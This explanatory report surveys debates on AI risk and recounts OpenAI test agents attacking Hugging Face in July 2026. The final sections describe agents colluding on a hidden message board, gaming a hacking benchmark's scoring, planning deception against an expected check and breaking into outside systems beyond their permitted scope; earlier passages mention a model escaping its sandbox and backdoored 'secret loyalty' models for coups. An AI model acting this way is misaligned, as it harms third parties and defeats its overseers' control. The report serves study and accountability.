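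One of their main examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a person using public information. But such an email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model can't access. To stop a model from ever writing a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model lacks. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be *downstream* of the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also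 work on messages written by people.

Jailbreaks are a different problem because they trick a model into breaking its own rules, while writing an ordinary-looking email breaks none. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix jailbreaks.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies similar reasoning to risk management in general. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay argues that weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, so it is a mistake to look at the levee alone. That is true, but a levee that held would still have kept out a great deal of water. Similarly, a model may be worth making safer even if it is only one part of the problem.

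### When a refusal is worth its cost

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to the first essay in May 2024 with a post called *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. In his view, deciding where each belongs takes skill, and blanket statements are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's position was not quite a blanket statement, because they said that training models to refuse some requests was useful. They also listed exceptions to their rule, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

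A correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports O'Keefe's case. They had listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that this blanket refusal is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write emails would be hard to justify. Refusal can therefore be right even when a model lacks context, provided that it does little enough harm to innocent users.

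Suppose a fraction q of the people who make a type of request mean harm, an answer adds H to the harm they do, and refusing an innocent person loses C in value. If the model cannot tell these people apart, it should refuse all of them when qH > (1 − q)C. With one malicious request in 10,000, H must be more than about 10,000 times C. A single phishing email, which will probably fail, may not do that much harm compared with the value of an ordinary email, but real help with a pandemic virus would easily pass the threshold. Anthropic's biological safeguards roughly follow this logic, and its verification programme for researchers supplies some of the context the model lacks.

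Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting capabilities through the training data, the learning process and the surrounding system, and argues that none of these is sufficient on its own. Removing an ability avoids the need to judge each user's intentions, but honest users lose access to it too.

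All of this depends on the size of H, the *extra* harm that an answer makes possible. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought H was small for biological weapons, because the information was already on the internet and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since tested part of that claim in a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. A virus used in gene therapy served as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials they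 needed. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Models of that period already outperformed experts on some written tests of biology. But only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences to participants trying to clone genes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that GPT-4's bar exam score, reportedly in the top 10 per cent, is weak evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job.

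The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This result counts slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they had listed keeping cells alive among the hard parts.

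The trial is good evidence that a model can score highly on a test without having a real-world effect. It is much weaker evidence about the current danger, because the models are more than a year old and the participants were novices. Someone with laboratory training might be better at spotting a wrong sequence and could get more help from the same model.

### The chain from capability to loss of control

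In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of an AI catastrophe as a chain with two links: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to humans losing control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so preventing a loss of control means breaking one of the links.

People who worry about superintelligence, such as Bostrom, tend to be pessimistic about preventing capable systems from getting enough power to cause a catastrophe, so they rely on alignment to stop powerful systems from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capable systems from getting that much power, and they do not expect alignment to be the main defence.

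Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering. One is *least privilege*, the computer security rule that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. An AI agent that books business trips may need access to a calendar and a spending limit, but it does not need access to the payroll. Engineers can also make actions reversible, monitor the system for odd behaviour, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action. They think the approver would usually end up approving actions without checking them, or else the business would lose to a less careful competitor.

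Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep to such limits largely out of self-interest. Before a system gets an important job, it will have to do less important ones well. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They also think that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and cite the self-driving car company Waymo, which did better than Cruise because it was more cautious.

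Narayanan and Kapoor use a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, to explain why people adopt complex AI slowly where safety is at stake. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The example also suggests, less reassuringly, that people can start using a system for an important task before anyone has properly established that it works.

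Carlsmith's worry that a system might deceive people by behaving well applies to the less important jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. They may be right, but Anthropic can do both and still found weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

### Power that nobody granted

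The most serious objection is that a capable system might acquire power that nobody granted it. Software enforces least privilege, and AI systems have become very good at finding flaws in software. Mythos 5.1, for example, got round its own sandbox. If a system can hack well enough, we can no longer judge its power from its list of permissions. In that case the first link is hard to break without either limiting the capability or making sure the system is not disposed to use it.

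Narayanan and Kapoor treat an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a form of misalignment. They would rely mostly on the downstream defences used against human attackers, such as hardening critical infrastructure, and they want defenders to have powerful AI so that they can find flaws first. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed a similar idea. This can work if defenders repair the flaws before attackers or an escaped system find them. It is less reassuring when the system escapes from its own developer before most defenders have been able to use it.

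Their advice also requires someone to keep measuring capability. In 2024 they compared openly released models with the tools attackers already had, and judged that the models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The same comparison could lead to a very different conclusion for a model like Mythos Preview. They want testers to give early warning of new offensive abilities, and would prefer outside testers because developers have little incentive to look hard.

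People also give AI systems a lot of power voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply written a year after the 2025 essay, points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely. The Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities, which is understandable but leaves a large gap in a theory about what organisations will allow AI to do.

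In the same reply, the critic disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The critic thinks nuclear war is a better comparison, because the danger from AI depends on billions of future choices about how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory supports the critic, because if the risk depends on how much power people give to AI systems, it cannot be a fixed fact that better measurements would reveal.

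Kapoor has since limited the thesis to the period before "strong" artificial general intelligence, if that ever arrives. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) records agreement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, that AI is mostly a normal technology until then. Both sides also expect AI to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand high reliability, but this does not settle whether people will wait that long to use it there.

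A system that has not been given access could break in or persuade someone to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible at both tasks.

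### The forecasting prediction

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Humans took the first two places in the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions, and an AI came third. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters then gave AI a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer round.

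On 5 September an AI won a forecasting contest, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's creator, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

This impressive result doesn't refute the prediction. Some of the questions were about things like the price of oil and an outbreak of hantavirus. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about *teams* of trained people with simple automated tools. Luck also matters. If half the serious contenders were AIs exactly as good as the humans, AIs would take at least three of the top five places half the time.

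Other evidence suggests that AI has caught up with skilled forecasters without clearly passing them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on the institute's own questions. Its author compares the tournaments to exhibition matches, despite working with an AI forecasting company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best humans at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

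Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things but considers this prediction an excellent test. If AI stops improving at the level of the best humans, they may be right that there is little left to gain. If it goes well beyond that level, they are wrong, and he expects a decisive answer within about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticises people who moved towards their view because one product, GPT-5, disappointed them, and one tournament is not a good reason to abandon that view either.

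The test will be fair only if the humans' "simple automated tools" remain simple. Top forecasters already use AI for research, and if they can use the system they are competing against, it will be hard for AI to win. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Garry Kasparov championed teams of humans and computers in chess after losing to a computer, and that by about 2013 the human had become useless. One could check whether the same is true of forecasting by testing whether a trained person improves the best AI's forecasts or makes them worse.

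### The persuasion prediction

AI has done better at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader and rated the position again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

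| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI also changed more minds. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Participants gave these ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings do not show how long the change lasted.

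The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide quickly. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result could lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. But people who use AI to run scams have no reason to limit it in this way.

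None of these conversations tested the prediction directly, because none asked people to act against their own interests. In a further study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. This comes closer to a test, since donors give up money. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that the prediction is already failing, and cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases involve terrible harm, but they do not compare AI with trained humans, and it is difficult to know how far the chatbots caused the deaths.

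Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds as they worded it. Their reason for making it looks weaker, because world-champion debaters were some way short of the limit, at least in writing. The condition about self-interest may also offer less protection than they suppose. An engineer who gives an AI agent wider network access, after the agent has explained at length why it needs it, probably won't think he is acting against his own interests.

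## The case that the danger lies in corporate decisions and concentrated power

The people who decide how much access an AI system gets usually work for an organisation with something to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such decisions mostly as engineering problems, while other critics see them as exercises of corporate power and think that talk of dangerous AI obscures who makes the decisions. A separate group fears concentrated power for almost the opposite reason. They expect AI to become extremely capable and to do exactly what its owners want.

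On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, the researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that likened language models to parrots repeating words without understanding them, published a hostile reply on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They thought the letter's fears about powerful digital minds distracted readers from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also thought that describing software as if it had a mind led people to trust its output too readily and to blame it for its makers' choices. They wanted the public to have a say in what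 companies build at all, while the letter focused mainly on the speed of development.

In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic, so even the apparent challengers depend on older, larger companies for computing power and customers. Banks, employers and immigration authorities use AI on people who cannot opt out. Brennan and colleagues say their objection holds whether or not the technology works well. They are right that an inaccurate system can do a lot of harm if it decides who gets a loan, and that a company can grow powerful by selling it. But someone could accept all this and still worry about a system that finds security flaws. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, combines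 the two concerns, taking long-term risks seriously but objecting to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the only focus.

In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues that monopoly power is itself a safety risk. He says software becomes unsafe when it is so complex that nobody can vouch for it, and that secrecy makes this worse because the firms that build products on a model cannot inspect it. He also distrusts certification, and cites the Peanut Corporation of America. When its peanuts tested positive for salmonella, its chief executive ordered staff to keep retesting until they got a negative result, and nine people died.

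The peanut case supports Dobbe's suspicion of companies that test their own products, but it also shows a problem with his side of the argument. Parnell was to blame, yet the same peanuts would have made people just as ill if an honest manager had shipped them by mistake. Without the positive tests, it would also have been harder to show that he knew about the danger. Holding AI companies responsible leaves their systems as dangerous as before, unless the companies change what they build or how they guard it to avoid punishment. To show that a company was reckless, an investigator usually has to know what its system could do.

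### Rogue agents and AI model hazards

The dispute about language became more practical after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that, "operating under reduced safeguards", took actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. This wording presents the models as the actors and leaves out who reduced the safeguards. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to a similar announcement in September, when OpenAI said its agents had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". The company had found 53 cases involving images that users had uploaded. It could have said that it had failed to stop its agents from posting users' images.

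Higgins thinks "rogue" implies that a system decided by itself to do something forbidden. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor whom Scientific American interviewed about the July attack, also denies that the agent was running amok. Higgins is less convincing when he suggests that OpenAI had not restricted its agents from hacking. He is writing about later incidents, and relies on a rather vague post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the Hugging Face case at least, there is evidence that an agent recognised a limit and ignored it. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reproduces a note in which an agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but added that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Eryk Salvaggio, who wrote the essay, also dislikes the word "rogue". He worries that the people who build and deploy these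 systems will hide behind the results.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose that investigators look instead for *AI model hazards*, meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which the law can hold a company accountable. They developed the idea in a report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they refuse to treat safety as a property of the model, but they focus mainly on what managers did.

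The change of words would alter what investigators ask first. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are all looking into OpenAI. An investigator who began by asking why the agents attacked Hugging Face might struggle to find out, because many of the people best placed to answer work for OpenAI, the main model involved is unreleased, and the science may not be good enough. An investigator looking for hazards would begin by asking who approved the reduced safeguards, who received the alerts, whether those people had the authority to stop the test, and why OpenAI resumed it after agents had compromised one of its own systems. Investigators can answer these questions from emails and witnesses, which the authorities can compel a company to produce.

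Those are also the questions the public knows least about. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR's report did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI had investigated. According to *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* in the Hindustan Times, the outside investigators struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model.

If investigators adopt this approach, a company will find it harder to argue that its agents' behaviour was too novel to foresee. If it argues that nobody understands its models, it also admits that it ran something it did not understand. In Business Phoenix's *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?* explains that negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. If staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, letting the agents continue may have been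 careless, even if nobody could have predicted that they would attack Hugging Face.

In Fortune (2026), Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California describes a "shell game", or "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each suggest that someone else is responsible. OpenAI would find it harder to shift the blame in the Hugging Face case, because it built the agents, ran them and was supposed to be watching them. It could still argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, and the columnist in In Business Phoenix thinks it may be too early to call the company negligent.

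This vocabulary is more useful for assigning responsibility than for preventing harm. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. But nobody is known to have decided to attack Hugging Face. A court could hold the company behind the agents responsible without asking why they did it, but anyone who wants to prevent a repeat has to find out. Designing safeguards also requires knowing what the agents can do and how often they try to get past restrictions.

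A September brief from a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly, summarised in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes two problems that the word "hazard" could blur. Errors that come from ignorance or chance often become rarer as a system becomes more competent, but if a capable system is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, more competence can make the trouble worse. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says people could lose control of a system if it has a goal they did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and works in an environment that doesn't stop it. Nguyen and colleagues concentrate on the environment. That is a sensible place for a regulator to start, because a company can disconnect a network today, whereas nobody knows how to remove unwanted goals reliably. However, disconnecting the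 network leaves the unwanted goal in place, and the system could still pursue it if somebody later makes another mistake with the network.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. They may be right about July, since OpenAI eventually shut the agents down. But Robinson describes a later "kill switch" that failed to stop an agent, so the July case is a poor basis for assuming that later agents can be controlled.

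The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn tells Scientific American that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, although they have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it. His point is a reason to doubt that bad management is the whole explanation, and it is decent evidence against blaming one company's habits. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is inherent in capable AI, because companies also have opposing incentives. They reward models for finishing tasks and compete on public benchmarks, where, according to Hindustan Times, a model that puts safety ahead of reward may lose ground. The behaviour could therefore come from training methods that the whole industry chose.

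Investigators could drop the word "rogue" with little loss, because it suggests a rebellion that nobody has demonstrated. "Misaligned" is more useful because it implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the developer. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still treats their behaviour as concerning, because they violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating, and it argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

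### Claims that are good for business

Brennan and colleagues suspect that predictions of all-powerful AI mainly serve the companies building it. If AGI will soon cure diseases and fix the climate, almost any investment looks justified. They think people who warn of extinction help the companies too, by making flawed products sound formidable and encouraging the American government to race China. They cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is relevant to the claim that AGI will arrive soon, but a system can be dangerous without being AGI.

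Calls for restraint have met the same suspicion. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* notes the scepticism that followed when Altman, Amodei and Musk, who usually disagree about regulation, all endorsed a slower pace. Hindustan Times objects that Amodei's proposals, which include curbing chip sales to China, would in effect preserve the dominance of a handful of companies. The objection is reasonable, because a rule that slows everyone down tends to keep the leaders ahead, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

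If a company would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, the claim is not evidence of danger. But some other evidence supports the companies. The AI Security Institute, whose tests confirmed that Mythos Preview could hack, has no model to sell. Fortune also quotes the institute on an incident that affected users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The institute said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Claims about security flaws are especially easy to check, because the software's maker can test whether the exploit works.

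Other claims have much less independent support. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) compares this warning with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report predates the summer's incidents, so it may be too reassuring, but Amodei's forecast still needs more support than his position provides.

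Brennan and colleagues could accept that some systems are very capable and still keep most of their argument, since controlling such a system gives a company more power. The AI Now Institute seems open to this view. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real concerns about AI safety from claims about extinction that she considers unsubstantiated, and wants companies to use established methods of risk assessment.

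### Corporations as runaway machines

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks technologists fear AI because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. In a 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, he discusses Elon Musk's example of a machine that keeps getting better at picking strawberries until it covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replies that start-ups already pursue growth this way and ignore whatever they damage. The machine lacks insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether a goal still makes sense. People who run corporations have that ability, but he thinks markets do not reward them for using it.

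The comparison between companies and AI systems works quite well. Profit is an imperfect proxy for what people want, much as a training reward is, and money is useful for almost any purpose. Large companies accumulate it and lobby against laws that would restrain them, often without any one employee wanting the harm that results. The comparison even appears in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which, according to Brennan and colleagues, treats AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

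Chiang meant to direct attention away from superintelligence, but his comparison gives Bostrom some support. If societies struggle to control corporations, which consist of people with consciences and which lawmakers have studied for centuries, they might find it even harder to control a more capable machine with an equally narrow goal. Chiang may be right that technologists believe in the danger because they are projecting, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

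The comparison fails in other respects. A corporation works at human speed and cannot make a thousand copies of its best engineer overnight. Governments can break it up or imprison its directors. It also needs employees, who may refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. In July, more than 1,300 AI industry workers signed a public letter calling for an option to manage the pace of development worldwide. By contrast, Guidelight's founder writes in DT Next that none of the 1,200 agents told OpenAI what the swarm was doing. Salvaggio's essay suggests this was because most of the agents were instances of one model, so running more of them mostly multiplied the same tendencies. A corporation that replaced its staff with such agents would be much closer to the machine Chiang describes.

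### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-enabled coups*, published by Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that someone could use a workforce like that to stage a coup. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, and they think it could happen even in an established democracy.

AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, starts with how people stage coups without AI. They need many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and enough of these people have to believe that the others will go along. In August 1991, hardliners confined the Soviet president to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building.

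Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of ruining it by refusing to take part. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI systems that always obey take over the work of 95 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Real people's decisions are not independent, because they watch one another and may all give way or all desert together. But even a dictator now needs a great many people to cooperate, and capable, obedient machines could make most of them unnecessary.

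Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. First, leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, whereas the soldiers and officials it replaced would have had some loyalty to the law. Second, the systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. For example, a developer might train a model to behave normally until a government had installed it throughout its armed forces, and then to serve one person. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems before anyone else has anything comparable.

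A system that reliably does what its owner wants would satisfy many people who worry about machines seizing power, but it is also what people plotting a coup would need. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup. This might be very effective, because if one copy of a model refuses, all 95 copies probably would. For the same reason, someone who could secretly change the training might remove all 95 refusals at once. The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the systems with enormous power after getting rid of the people who could have restrained the systems. If the systems did have goals of their own, the coup would make it easier for them to take over.

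The argument depends on highly capable AI. Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in fields like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Today's systems seem closest to that level in hacking, and a plotter would still need people or robots to occupy buildings. Brennan and colleagues describe a different danger, in which politicians use the promise of AI to justify dismantling parts of the American government, whether or not the AI can do the work. This could badly damage public services, but a leader who replaced loyal officials with software that didn't work would probably lose power.

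Someone who fears coups has a reason to dislike some ordinary safety measures. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, it kept a powerful hacking tool from most criminals but gave a small group something nobody else had. Publishing the weights would have ended that exclusivity, but it would also have given criminals the tool. A compromise would be to give several institutions that don't answer to the same person, such as rival companies, courts and legislatures, enough access to notice if one of the others misused the system.

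## What caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some people see the attack as evidence that AI risk comes mainly from what the systems can do, because the agents broke into a company without human direction. Others see it as evidence that the developers are the main source of risk, pointing out that OpenAI kept testing after several alarms. Most of what the public knows comes from two documents published on 26 August: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The second is by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

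### The test and the attack

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. It also left out the products' standing instructions and the second model that reviews risky actions. Testing without classifiers is normal, but it left OpenAI relying heavily on isolation. Every agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from other agents.

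About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, and never intended to release it.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not produce the required attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 per cent were impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Nobody had meant to include impossible tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards and gave some of them enough computing time to run for days.

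On 8 July, agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours of starting, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the academic paper on ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its calculated flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for deceptive ways to get past the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

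About 700 agents joined the attack. As it accelerated, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories. In the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone.

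### What OpenAI noticed, and what it decided

OpenAI gives its own account of the warnings it received. The table follows its dates.

| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | It mentions no decision to stop the agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
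| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service | It took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | | It resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | It asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | It began stopping ExploitGym runs, then told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |
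| 23–29 July | Staff found one more version of the research model still in use | It reported the model's family shut down on 23 July, ended the model's training and use on 25 July, and shut down the remaining version on 29 July |

OpenAI has since traced the behaviour to training runs in May, before the first warning, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The 27 June alert is more awkward for the company, because the on-call staff correctly identified what the agents were doing. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or how much it mattered, when the company was repairing the service in early July. If both statements are true, what the on-call staff knew either never reached those leaders or reached them in a form that did not convey its importance. Leveson's theory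 of accidents is largely about such failures. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Nguyen and colleagues call the same events a 64-day sequence of operational failures, counting from 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the remaining version of the model. But responders began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, the 54th day, six days after the attack ended. The 46 days between the first observation and the attack, and the four days between the resumption of testing and the attack, are more relevant to prevention. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June, although Wijk and colleagues counted them between 8 and 13 July. This matters because staff who watched 1,200 agents conspire and let them continue would have been much more reckless than staff who saw an early version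 of the message board.

### Better evidence about the agents than about the company

The outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, six of them about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which Wijk and colleagues added at OpenAI's request, was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to fix things, or examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

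OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text), so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, but the investigators say they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

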